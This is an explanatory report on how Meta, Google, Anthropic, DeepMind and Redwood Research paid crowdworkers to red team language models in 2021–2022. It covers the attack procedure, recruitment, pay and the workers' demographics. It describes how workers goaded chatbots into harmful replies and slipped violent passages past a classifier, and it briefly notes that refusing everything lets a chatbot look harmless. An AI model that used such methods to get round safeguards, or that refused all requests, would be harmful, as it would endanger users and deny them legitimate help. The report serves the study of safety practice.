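# Crowdworkers who red teamed early language models, 2021 to 2022: recruitment, representativeness and wellbeing

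## What was crowdworker red teaming, and why did developers use it?

Crowdworker red teaming means paying people on online job platforms to provoke an AI system into harmful output, so that its developer can find the system's failures and train it to avoid them. It became part of building chatbots between 2020 and 2022, when Meta, Google, Anthropic, DeepMind and the nonprofit Redwood Research each ran such a project.

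Most of the systems that crowdworkers attacked were chatbots built on language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. This lets it continue a conversation, and a chatbot is a language model that a developer has set up to play one side. Much of the training text comes from the internet, so the model also picks up insults, prejudice and dangerous advice. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce such output in order to find and fix its failures. The term comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. An attack is one conversation in which a red teamer tries to do this.

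A crowdworker is a person who takes short tasks or contracts through an online platform, usually as an independent contractor. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), workers choose from a list of small tasks and earn a set amount for each. On Upwork, which is closer to ordinary hiring, a client engages a freelancer and can pay by the hour. Research panels such as Prolific sign people up for studies, and researchers can filter them by traits such as country or education. Surge AI supplies vetted workers specifically to label data for AI models and test the models, so the developer does not have to recruit them itself.

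Anthropic used both MTurk and Upwork. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that hourly pay on Upwork made it easier to encourage careful conversations. MTurk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

### One attack, step by step

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, gives the fullest public description of the task. A worker first accepted the terms, which warned of upsetting content, and typed a short description of the planned attack, such as getting the chatbot to help rob a bank. The worker then wrote an opening message, and the screen showed two possible answers from the chatbot. The worker picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation from there, choosing between two new answers after each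 message.

Anthropic asked for four rounds of this but did not enforce the number, and most conversations lasted one to four rounds. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Each task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics. The software assigned workers at random to one of several models, some with safety training and some without, and did not reveal which one was answering.

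Anthropic showed workers two replies to each message, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad one. A language model's output is partly random, so the same message can produce a mild reply one time and a vicious one the next. Showing two replies also gave Anthropic thousands of pairs it could use for training, each with one reply marked as worse.

### How the choices reached the finished model

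Anthropic used these pairs to train a preference model, a second model that reads an answer and scores it. A worker had picked the worse answer in each pair, and Anthropic trained the preference model to give that answer the lower score.

The gap between two scores has a definite meaning. If one answer scores higher than another by an amount Δ, the preference model in effect predicts that a person would prefer it with probability

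1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The formula predicts that people will choose either response equally often when the gap in scores is 0, and will choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and about 88% when it is 2. Bai and colleagues checked these predictions against choices that the preference model had not seen in training. When they trained the model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, people chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than the formula predicted.

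Anthropic then used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot drafts 16 answers, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the score as a reward during training and gradually adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Rejection sampling needs extra computing every time somebody uses the chatbot. RLHF needs a lot of computing during training, but afterwards the chatbot runs without the preference model because the workers' judgements have already shaped its answers.

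A chatbot can score perfectly on harmlessness by refusing to answer anything. Anthropic therefore also ran a task in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful answer. It trained the preference model on workers' choices from both tasks.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately gave the workers no definition of "harmful", so the preference model learned whatever the workers took the word to mean. On about 320 comparisons from the combined data, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the workers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, plausibly because training on many people's choices evens out some individual mistakes. However, this training cannot remove a leaning that most of the workers share.

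Because workers always continued from the worse answer, the conversations got worse as they went on. The resulting data contained many examples of bad behaviour but few good replies to bad requests. Bai and colleagues came to think this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have workers mostly pick the better answer.

### Where the method came from

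The practice grew out of work on filters for offensive language. In 2019 Emily Dinan and colleagues published a method called "build it, break it, fix it". Researchers build a classifier, a program that labels messages offensive or inoffensive. Crowdworkers then try to break it by writing offensive messages that it labels inoffensive. The researchers fix it by retraining it on those messages, and the cycle repeats. The method produced about 16,000 examples that were harder to classify than the usual training data, and each round made the classifier more difficult to break.

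However, people wrote all of that text. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) instead had crowdworkers talk to a chatbot and try to goad it into an offensive reply. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed what share of the population would think so. Three other people then checked the labels. The team, at Facebook (now Meta), called the method Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

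The results were good enough to explain why others copied the method. In a test built from 180 adversarial conversations, Meta's chatbot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time with no filter, 78.2% with the 2019 filter, and 94.4% with a filter trained on both the older data and the new conversations. The new conversations account for only about seven points of that improvement, or about 13 replies out of 180, because a better classifier that Meta trained on the older data alone already reached 87.2%. The test conversations also came from the same collection exercise as the new training data, which gave the new filter an advantage.

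Ganguli and colleagues name Meta's project among the closest to their own.

### The projects compared

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google used crowdworkers to red team a family of chatbot models. Participants had natural conversations with the chatbot, conversations on sensitive topics, and adversarial conversations meant to provoke an unsafe reply. Other workers then judged every reply against a written list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if at least two of three raters found that it breached none of them. Google trained LaMDA to predict these ratings and to discard draft answers when the predicted safety was too low.

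*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind narrowed the task for its chatbot Sparrow. DeepMind gave each participant a single rule, such as a ban on offering financial advice, and asked them to get the chatbot to break it in conversation. The participant then reported whether it had. DeepMind called this adversarial probing, and used the reports to train a model that estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule.

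Redwood Research's system continued short stories instead of chatting with users. Workers looked for passages that would get a violent continuation past its safeguards.

In the table below, a single year is the year of publication. "Unreported" means the developer left the detail out of its account of its data collection, and a dash marks a cell left blank.

| Developer and source | Dates | Platform | Workers | Conversations | Published about the workers |
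|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue: Xu and colleagues | 2020 | Unreported | Unreported | 5,784 | Country and language (English speakers in the US) |
| Google, LaMDA: Thoppilan and colleagues | 2022 | Unreported for writers; unnamed vendor for raters | Writers: 106 volunteers (repeat participants counted more than once) and 20 crowdworkers. Raters: 116 | About 8,000, of all three kinds | Demographics of writers and raters |
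| Anthropic, first paper: Bai and colleagues | April 2022 | MTurk and Upwork | About 20 supplied some 80% of the data | About 44,000 red-team comparisons, or roughly 11,000 conversations | Vetting; agreement with researchers |
| Anthropic, second paper: Ganguli and colleagues | November 2021 to June 2022 | MTurk (307) and Upwork (17) | 324 | 38,961 | Demographics of 115 workers; attacks per worker; wellbeing survey of reviewers |
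| DeepMind, Sparrow: Glaese and colleagues | 2022 | Unnamed crowdsourcing platform | Total unreported | 14,576 | Demographics; wellbeing surveys |
| Redwood Research, violent story completions | 2022 | Contractors, some through Surge AI | – | None (story passages) | – |

Anthropic's two papers describe the same models and the same kind of data, so adding their totals would very probably count some data twice. Google's 8,000 conversations include many that involved no attack. Most of the people who wrote the 8,000 were volunteers, including Google employees, so LaMDA is only partly a case of crowdworker red teaming.

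### Why developers turned to crowds

Language models may rarely fail in normal conversation. Glaese and colleagues found that their starting model seldom produced harmful language unless a user pushed it, so developers needed people to provoke failures deliberately. They needed thousands of attempts because training a preference model takes many examples. Anthropic collected 17,739 attacks on a single model, mainly to train its preference models. Few companies had enough staff to spare for this work, and MTurk could supply the volume quickly.

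Crowdworkers were also cheap relative to the total cost of red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, or about $1.50 an attack, while engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. They still describe manual red teaming as expensive at scale, and DeepMind's researchers say much the same of adversarial conversations. In 2022 researchers were already trying a cheaper substitute, having one language model attack another, but they still relied on crowdworkers. The automated method that Anthropic's team discusses started from Meta's crowdworker conversations, and DeepMind used machine-written attacks to supplement human ones.

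Developers could also have recruited experts, as OpenAI did when it chose specialists in particular fields to red team its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic, by contrast, did not know what its crowdworkers were expert in. A crowd offered variety. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about the same return on investment as a smaller dataset that they had checked more strictly. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that the attacks they collected were more varied than Meta's, but they did not measure this, and they note that having more data would explain at least part of the difference. A small part of their crowd also supplied most of the ideas, since about 50 of the 324 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks.

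The last reason is that harm had no agreed definition that developers could program in. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. Harm fits that description well, because a person can often tell which of two answers is worse without being able to state the rule. Developers could therefore ask people to choose between two answers without first defining harm.

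Google and DeepMind instead wrote down their standards for harm, and DeepMind's researchers argue that asking about one rule at a time let them find and repair specific failures. But a written list contains only the harms its writers thought of, and Glaese and colleagues say theirs was incomplete. Leaving harm undefined avoids that limit but makes the standard depend on who happens to take the task. Xu and colleagues saw this problem in their own data. All their annotators were English speakers in the United States, and a test example counted only if several of them agreed on it, so the test could miss language that offends mainly a minority group.

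## How were the workers found and selected?

A developer's choice of workers affects what the model learns, but the developers selected mainly for data quality. They wanted people who wrote well and understood the task, and they relied heavily on those who kept returning for more work. Only Google describes trying to recruit a representative mix of people.

### Anthropic's two groups

Anthropic first recruited on MTurk, inviting workers who lived in the United States and held the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on earlier tasks. Bai and colleagues report that the company also tried MTurk's general and international workers and got considerably worse data from them. They based this judgment on spot-checks of conversations and acknowledge that they made no systematic study, so the decision to restrict the project to one country and to people with an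 established record on the platform rested on an informal impression.

Anthropic waited to see which of the workers it had invited did the most work, then looked closely only at those people. These roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data for the helpfulness and red teaming tasks combined. The researchers judged them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and put the ones they liked on a list of select workers. They banned a small number of others for very poor data. They also hired freelancers on Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

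Anthropic considered MTurk workers for the list only after they had held many conversations, so a thoughtful worker who held five good ones and then left had little chance of getting on it.

The select group had about 30 people, roughly half from each platform. Anthropic regularly sent them high-priority tasks and talked to them every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they could report bugs and discuss difficult cases. The MTurk half usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, about four to six times as many per person as the other half. Bai and colleagues attributed the gap to MTurk workers choosing to take on more tasks and to payment by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations.

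Anthropic drew the remaining MTurk workers, the general group, from the same pool of US-based Masters. It gave them mainly red-team tasks, on a less regular schedule. Many of the people who attacked the chatbot had therefore never passed the writing check. A Slack message to select workers included tips for tricking the chatbot into bad behaviour, so they did some red teaming too. It is unclear how the attacks divided between the two groups, because the data Anthropic released show each attacker's platform but not whether the person was a select worker.

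Ganguli and colleagues say that all 324 members of their red team lived in the United States, but only the earlier paper, by Bai and colleagues, describes the Masters qualification. The two papers seem to describe the same people, because the survey answers that Ganguli and colleagues publish for 115 red teamers match, category by category, those that Bai and colleagues publish for 115 members of the general group. Bai and colleagues also list 28 select workers separately, whom Ganguli and colleagues omit. Anthropic's published demographics for its red team are therefore very probably those of the general group alone.

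### Writing as a stand-in for judgement

Companies that hire people to label data usually check their labels against known answers. Researchers label a small set of examples themselves, mix these "golden" examples into everyone's work, and see who labels them correctly. They also give some items to several people and measure how often their labels match.

According to Bai and colleagues, this did not suit open-ended conversations. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations, but agreement between the author and the reviewer was a poor guide to quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between the two replies became harder, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement could have removed some of the most interesting workers. Anthropic was also updating its models frequently, which changed the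 replies workers were comparing.

The company relied instead on the conjecture that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the chatbot would also be better at telling which reply was more harmful. The researchers could easily check someone's writing, and they trusted their intuition about it.

One result in the same paper counts against the conjecture. The researchers spot-checked workers' conversations and compared the results with the same workers' performance as reviewers. The two matched poorly, but they should have matched fairly well if good writers were reliably good judges. The reviewing scores were noisy, for the reasons above, which could have hidden a real link. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that Anthropic was selecting for judgement.

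Bai and colleagues in effect defend the approach by noting that they got their results without sophisticated quality controls. That is a reasonable defence of the data as a whole, but it does not show that the select workers judged harm better than the people Anthropic passed over.

A check on writing favours people who write fluent, inventive English and whose work the researchers find interesting. These qualities are useful for writing attacks, but they matter less for the other half of the job, which was choosing the worse of two replies. A person can recognise an insult aimed at people like them without being able to write well about it.

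### How few people wrote most of the attacks

About 50 workers, roughly 15% of the red team, made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues do not give averages, but based on the published figures, these workers averaged roughly 620 attacks each and the other 274 averaged about 28.

Workers could finish at least two five-conversation tasks an hour. At that pace, a rough estimate from the same figures is that the 50 prolific workers spent an average of at most about 62 hours each on attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, far less than full-time work. The others averaged less than three hours, and most did little more than try the task.

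Workers could take another task when they finished one, so much of this concentration probably came from individual workers choosing to continue. It could still have distorted the results, because if a few skilled attackers had happened to face one chatbot more often than another, that chatbot would have looked weaker than it was. Ganguli and colleagues therefore reran their analysis with a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline for success and adjusted for the platform and how harmful the planned attack sounded. Their main findings about which chatbots were harder to attack remained the same.

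This is good evidence that the comparison between chatbots did not depend on a few unusual people, but the analysis does not cover attacks that none of the 50 thought of.

Participant numbers in the released data run from 0 to 318, which makes 319 people instead of 324. Before releasing the data, Anthropic removed conversations that might contain personal information, and this may have removed every attack by a few people.

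### DeepMind's entry requirements

DeepMind screened workers mainly before they started. Glaese and colleagues recruited through an unnamed online crowdsourcing platform and accepted only native English speakers who lived in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree. Participants then practised on five to ten tasks that the researchers had written by hand. After each task, they saw the correct answer and an explanation of why an expert would choose it.

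DeepMind also added comprehension checks, examples whose answers should be obvious to anyone who understood the task. It discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right.

This pass mark applied to people who compared the chatbot's replies or rated whether a conversation broke a rule. DeepMind asked people doing adversarial probing only some simple questions about the instructions. The difference is understandable, because a rating can be plainly wrong in a way that a newly invented attack can't. But DeepMind also trained a model on the attackers' own reports of whether they had succeeded, and this was the part of their job most like rating, even though they didn't have to pass the raters' test.

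Glaese and colleagues say they used the tutorials and checks to ensure quality, and argue that human supervision works only if the humans are well informed and motivated. They give no separate reason for requiring a degree. The requirement presumably favours people who are comfortable with detailed written instructions, which is useful when the rule changes from one conversation to the next. It also excludes everyone without a degree, however well they might have done on the comprehension checks.

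Although DeepMind had selected educated participants and trained them, they often disagreed about what a good answer was. When they chose the best of three replies, they agreed with each other 67% of the time, excluding ties, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44.

### Google, Meta and Redwood Research

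Google recruited people separately to write conversations and to judge them, and everyone in both groups was in the United States. Google says it paid special attention at both stages to finding a representative set of voices, but its account of recruitment describes no quotas or other method for doing so. It also acknowledges that its recruitment overrepresented people aged 25 to 34.

For quality control, Google first tested the judging task on 10 people, who each labelled 25 conversations. Four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning then judged 100 conversations and explained each decision using Google's written safety objectives. Because these objectives already defined what counted as unsafe, Google could use the specialists' answers as a standard for checking the crowdworkers, much like the golden labels that Anthropic found hard to use.

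Meta disclosed the least about recruitment. It names MTurk as the source of a smaller, separate set of 131 conversations on sensitive topics such as politics and religion, so MTurk is a plausible source for the adversarial conversations too, but Meta does not confirm this.

Redwood Research used the widest mix of channels, hiring contractors through Upwork, Surge AI and a Facebook post (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). Some contractors labelled whether story passages contained an injury, and some tried to write injuries that Redwood's classifier would miss. A few of these attacks may have come from people outside this workforce, since the paper's acknowledgements thank Kelsey Piper for organising a party to collect more of them.

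Redwood could test its labellers strictly because it defined harm narrowly, as a new or worsened injury at least as serious as a bruise or a cut. Labellers had to give the same answers as Redwood's staff on ten test passages, and staff audited some of their later work. More than 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

Redwood screened the attacks people wrote rather than the writers. The software accepted a passage only if the classifier gave it less than a 5% chance of containing an injury and the writer believed it did contain one. Labellers then judged the passage themselves. This kept failed attacks out of the data without anyone having to predict who would be good at writing them, but it worked only because Redwood was looking for a single, clearly defined failure.

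### What Surge AI supplied

Redwood's project offers the clearest record of Surge AI's part in this early work. Ziegler and colleagues report that Surge AI's workers labelled story passages in the company's own software, while Redwood's other labellers could use a website Redwood had built. In the acknowledgements, they thank "Surge and our contractors" together for labelling and for writing adversarial examples, so it is unclear whether Surge AI's workers wrote any of these examples or only labelled them.

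Redwood could not report its workers' hourly pay because it had contracted the labelling to another company and did not have the figures. Because of a miscommunication with its vendor, workers labelled one of the main test sets without an "Unsure" option.

*DOC* (2022), a study of computer-written stories rather than red teaming, reports that Surge AI described its workers as "highly skilled and educated native speakers". The researchers added no filters, so only the company's word supports that description. They also paid Surge AI to build one of their tasks from their instructions, and the same 20 people worked on all five phases of it. By the end of 2022, a client could buy the workers, the software and the task setup from one supplier.

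Anthropic counts 324 people in its red team, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork, so none of them came from Surge AI. Google does not name its vendor and DeepMind does not name its platform, but nothing in either account suggests that Surge AI was involved.

### What the filters selected for

Google, Anthropic and DeepMind each drew their crowdworkers from a single country. The workers therefore shared a language and many cultural references with most of the researchers, and the work was easier to organise. *STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming study in which participants spent more than 3,200 hours on attacks and ratings, also used only people living in one country, the United States, and gives logistical reasons for this.

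The Masters qualification favours people who have spent a lot of time on MTurk and know how to keep clients satisfied, which makes careless or fraudulent work less likely. These workers are also used to getting through small tasks efficiently, which can be a drawback in red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues found workers who reused one sentence as a template, asking for an insult that began with a particular letter and was aimed at a particular group, then changing the letter and the group.

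Free time and stamina did more than any formal requirement to determine whose attacks filled Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues thought that long experience might have made some workers' conversations more unusual, because Anthropic discouraged repetition. They also expected that the quality of the workforce had improved over the project. Relying on a few regulars may therefore have helped in some ways, but it reduced variety, which was one of the main reasons for using a crowd.

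The work probably also selected for people who could tolerate the material, although no developer intended this. Anthropic frequently invited workers to switch to the helpfulness task. DeepMind let participants skip tasks and rules without penalty, and Google let them end a session if they felt uncomfortable. These protections were sensible, but they also made it easy for the people who most disliked the material to leave. Those who stayed long enough to write hundreds of attacks were probably less troubled by it than those who tried the task once and stopped. To check this, a developer would have had to ask the people who left why they did.

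## What were they paid, and what did the pay reward?

Most of Anthropic's red teamers earned a flat fee for each set of five conversations. At the pace the company estimated, this came to $15 to $19 an hour, which was good pay for MTurk. But careful attacks earned no more than hasty ones, so the fee rewarded people for finishing quickly.

### What the developers disclosed

Ganguli and colleagues report that Anthropic paid its MTurk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 a set and its Upwork freelancers at least $20 an hour. They do not explain why the MTurk fee varied. One likely reason is that Anthropic paid more for tasks that took longer, a practice Bai and colleagues describe.

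Glaese and colleagues report that DeepMind required its researchers to pay participants at least the living wage for their location, and that an independent ethics committee reviewed the rates. The participants lived in Britain, where "living wage" could mean either of two rates. The government calls its legal minimum for older workers the National Living Wage, which from April 2022 was £9.50 an hour for people aged 23 and over. The Living Wage Foundation campaigns for a voluntary rate based on living costs, which it had set at £9.90, or £11.05 in London.

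Redwood Research said it did not report pay because an outside company handled the labelling. That explains only part of the gap, because Redwood presumably knew what it paid the contractors it hired itself. It did keep unusually good records of time. In the final test of its classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors clock in and out to measure how long each successful attack took, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Redwood published how much time an attack required, but not the wage.

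Thoppilan and colleagues give no rate for the safety raters whom Google hired through a vendor.

### What the fee came to per hour

Anthropic estimated that workers completed at least two sets an hour, so the lower fee came to at least $15 an hour and the higher one to at least $19. California's minimum wage in 2022 was $15, so Ganguli and colleagues conclude that Anthropic paid at or above it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the pace:

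| Time per set | Hourly pay at $7.50 a set | Hourly pay at $9.50 a set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $22.50 | $28.50 |
| 30 minutes | $15.00 | $19.00 |
| 40 minutes | $11.25 | $14.25 |
| 60 minutes | $7.50 | $9.50 |

To reach $15 an hour at the lower fee, a worker had to plan, hold and rate each conversation in six minutes. That is plausible for someone who has done it many times but tight for a newcomer, and most of the 324 workers made few attacks. Ganguli and colleagues estimate two sets an hour but don't show how completion times varied, so some workers may well have earned less than the minimum.

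Bai and colleagues had set a higher standard in April 2022, writing that Anthropic tried to pay all workers "significantly above" California's minimum. Two sets an hour at $7.50 each comes to $15, which only just reaches that minimum. Both accounts could be true if most workers were much faster than two sets an hour, which is possible because Anthropic described that estimate as a lower bound. The top of the range is uncertain too. If Anthropic paid $9.50 mainly for slower tasks, workers who received it may have earned less than $19 an hour. The range of $15 to $19 is calculated from the fees and one assumed speed, and nobody measured whether workers' actual earnings fell within it.

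California's minimum wage was also a fairly high benchmark for a workforce spread across the United States, since the federal minimum was $7.25 an hour and many states used it.

### What the whole dataset cost

The published dataset contains 38,961 attacks, or about 7,800 sets of five. At the MTurk fees, these would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000, which fits the company's figure of at least $60,000.

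The match is only approximate, because the 17 Upwork freelancers earned an hourly rate and Amazon charges clients a commission on top of what workers receive. Anthropic also paid Upwork freelancers to rate 1,000 of the conversations, with three people reading each one. Even at five minutes a reading, that would have added only about $5,000.

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. At $1.50 to $1.90 an attack, Anthropic therefore paid roughly $4.30 to $5.40 for each one the worker considered successful. It was also buying training data in the form of comparisons between replies. A conversation typically produced about four, so each comparison cost less than 50 cents.

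Most workers earned little. The 50 or so most prolific workers averaged about 125 sets each, which paid roughly $930 to $1,180 over the eight months of the project. Everyone else averaged between five and six sets, or about $40 to $55. These figures assume that everyone was an MTurk worker, which is nearly true. Even the most prolific workers were probably supplementing other income, since few people could live on $150 a month.

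### How payment by the task shaped the attacks

A worker paid by the task can earn more per hour only by finishing each task sooner, which was easy to do in red teaming. Anthropic asked for four rounds but did not enforce this, so a worker could stop after one or two. A worker could also skim the two replies before choosing the worse one, or reuse an idea.

Some workers reused ideas, such as an insult template in which they changed only the target group and the first letter. With ten groups and 26 letters, one template could produce 260 attacks, or 52 sets, worth at least $390. Ganguli and colleagues attribute such strategies to MTurk's incentives, since workers there earn more by completing more tasks in the same time.

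Anthropic's safeguards did not stop workers from using the templates. The instructions asked for creativity, and workers had to describe each planned attack before starting, but they could reuse a description as easily as an attack. Ganguli and colleagues do not report how many of the 38,961 attacks came from templates, though they warn in the dataset's documentation that many are redundant with one another. The number of distinct attacks is therefore lower than the total, by an unknown amount.

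Repeating the same request about many groups has some value, because a chatbot that refuses to insult one group may insult another. But a researcher could generate those requests with a few lines of code, and Anthropic was paying people because it wanted ideas that a program would not produce.

Evidence on the wider effect of the pay is weaker. The MTurk half of the select group produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, but those workers also took on more tasks. The figure is consistent with rushing, though without records of hours it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from working faster rather than working longer hours.

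But workers who hoped for more tasks had some reason to take care, because they had a chance of joining the select group and risked being banned. Workers who planned to do a few sets and leave had much less reason.

### Why Anthropic did not pay for success

None of Anthropic's published rates depended on whether an attack succeeded. The workers themselves judged success, so a bonus for it would have paid them to exaggerate. It would also have encouraged them to repeat whatever had worked before, when Anthropic wanted to explore many kinds of harm.

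Paying for each successful attack can also reduce workers' hourly earnings as the model improves. Redwood's contractors, working without special tools, needed an average of 20 minutes to find a passage that fooled the original classifier, and 44 minutes after Redwood had trained the classifier on earlier attacks. At a hypothetical $5 per success, their earnings would have fallen from $15 an hour to less than $7. Redwood also built a tool that suggested words to change, which cut the 44 minutes to 26. With that tool, workers would have earned about $11.50 an hour, still less than at the start.

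Anthropic paid a flat fee, so a worker assigned to the chatbot that was hardest to attack earned as much per set as one assigned to the easiest, provided that both chatbots replied equally fast.

### How Anthropic tried to correct the incentive

The rejection-sampling chatbots replied more slowly than the others, and workers paid by the task received nothing for the extra wait. Ten extra seconds per message would add more than three minutes to a set of five four-round conversations. A worker who normally finished the set in half an hour would then earn about $13.50 an hour instead of $15.

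Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic raised the fee for these models after workers complained. It also often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems, since a crash cost them money that freelancers paid by the hour would not have lost. These remedies were sensible, but they relied on workers noticing a problem and reporting it. That was easier for the select group, who were in daily contact with the company, than for the many red teamers outside that group, although they could also contact the researchers.

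Specialists in online safety had advised Anthropic to pay workers for their time, partly to reduce stress. Anthropic paid by the hour when it hired Upwork freelancers to review finished attacks. It paid the MTurk workers who wrote most of those attacks by the task, because MTurk is designed around that form of payment.

Cost was probably not the main obstacle to hourly pay. If workers completed two sets an hour, paying everyone the Upwork rate of $20 an hour would have cost about $78,000, at most $20,000 more than the task fees. That is a small addition to a total of $600,000 or more, including engineering and computing. The harder problem was that hourly pay requires somebody to track the hours, and it rewards slowness unless the client also checks the work. On MTurk, Anthropic could have timed each set and used bonuses to raise slow workers' pay to a guaranteed hourly rate. This would have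 removed the penalty for taking care while still letting fast workers earn more.

### Against other MTurk work and the standards of the time

Anthropic paid well by the standards of Mechanical Turk. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues examined 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum of $7.25. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but clients who paid less posted far more of the work.

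The comparison makes Anthropic's pay look somewhat better than it was. Hara and colleagues counted unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that clients then rejected, while Anthropic's estimate covers only the time spent on its own task. Their data were also several years old by 2022 and included workers without the Masters qualification, who have access to fewer of the better jobs. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between $2 and $15.

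MTurk was a low standard for judging pay. In November 2022 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI developers, published a case study with DeepMind on how to treat people who label data and give feedback to AI systems. Its guidelines advise developers to choose a suitable payment model, pay everyone above the local living wage and run a pilot before the main project. The pilot shows how long the task really takes, which developers need to know to set a fair fee per task.

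DeepMind's policy for Sparrow closely resembles this guidance, which DeepMind helped to develop. Anthropic had finished collecting its attacks by June 2022, so it could not have followed the November publication. It also used a different benchmark, a single state's minimum wage, which is easy to check but does not show whether a worker in an expensive city could live on the pay.

### Contractors, employees and the lawsuits that followed

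Crowdworkers usually work as independent contractors, so $15 an hour is worth less to them than to an employee. In the United States, contractors pay both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which leaves them about a dollar an hour worse off at that wage. They also lack paid leave, overtime pay and unemployment insurance. Minimum-wage law generally does not cover genuine contractors either, so Anthropic may have had no legal duty to meet the standard it used to judge its pay.

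Red teaming has since spread to a wider range of workers. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* growing efforts to move the work from company employees to outside vendors, often overseas. They argue that outsourcing leaves workers with fewer legal protections and less secure jobs, and that spreading small pieces of work across many countries makes those protections harder to enforce. They add that some experts receive software credits, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Their essay draws on the history of social media moderation and includes no new survey of red teamers' pay. Anthropic's early project, which they cite, fits the pattern only partly, because Anthropic recruited people in the United States directly through two platforms.

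Workers have begun to challenge their status in court. In May 2025 a proposed class action in California accused Surge AI of wrongly classifying people who trained chatbots as independent contractors and of failing to pay them for required training. Contractors had filed suits against Scale AI, another large supplier of data workers, in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging misclassification and underpayment. The allegations concern the companies' general data work rather than the red-teaming projects of 2021 and 2022. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI's compliance with federal wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

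California is a natural place for such cases because its law presumes that workers are employees. To treat someone as a contractor, a company generally has to show that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. The second condition is difficult for a company that mainly sells the labour of people who label data and test chatbots. If a court finds that these workers are employees, the company must pay them at least the minimum wage for every hour they work, however slowly they work.

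## How closely did they resemble the wider population?

Anthropic's red team was whiter, better educated and more middle-aged than the United States population, and apparently had very few Hispanic workers, according to a survey that about a third of the team answered. The company's researchers acknowledge the differences in race and education but do not discuss age or Hispanic origin, although whole groups were almost missing from the survey responses.

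### Anthropic's survey beside the census

Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to fill in a short demographic survey and published the answers of 115 people. The table compares these respondents with American adults. The last column shows how many of the 115 would be in each group if the sample were perfectly representative.

| Group | Anthropic respondents | Share of 115 | Share of US adults | Expected among 115 |
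|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94 | 81.7% | 62.2% (not Hispanic) | 72 |
| Black | 10 | 8.7% | 11.4% | 13 |
| Asian | 3 | 2.6% | 6.0% | 7 |
| Hispanic | 1 | 0.9% | 16.0% | 18 |
| Women | 60 | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0 | 0% | 12% | 14 |
| Aged 25–34 | 29 | 25.2% | 17% | 20 |
| Aged 35–44 | 39 | 33.9% | 16% | 19 |
| Aged 45–54 | 27 | 23.5% | 16% | 18 |
| Aged 55–64 | 16 | 13.9% | 17% | 19 |
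| Aged 65 and over | 2 | 1.7% | 22% | 25 |
| College degree | 74 | 64.3% | 35.0% (bachelor's or higher) | 40 |

The age shares come from 2020 census totals in *Profile of General Population and Housing Characteristics*, a table published by SEWRPC, a regional planning agency in Wisconsin. The table groups 15- to 19-year-olds together, so the shares are based on the assumption that two-fifths of them were adults. The other US figures come from NCES, the federal education statistics centre, and cover people aged 25 and over. This is a fair comparison because none of the crowdworkers reported being under 25.

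With only 115 respondents, some of the gaps could be due to chance. A random sample of American adults that size would include three or fewer Asian people about one time in twelve, and ten or fewer Black people about one time in five. The number of women is almost exactly what one would expect. Chance cannot plausibly explain the figures for Hispanic workers, the youngest and oldest adults, or education.

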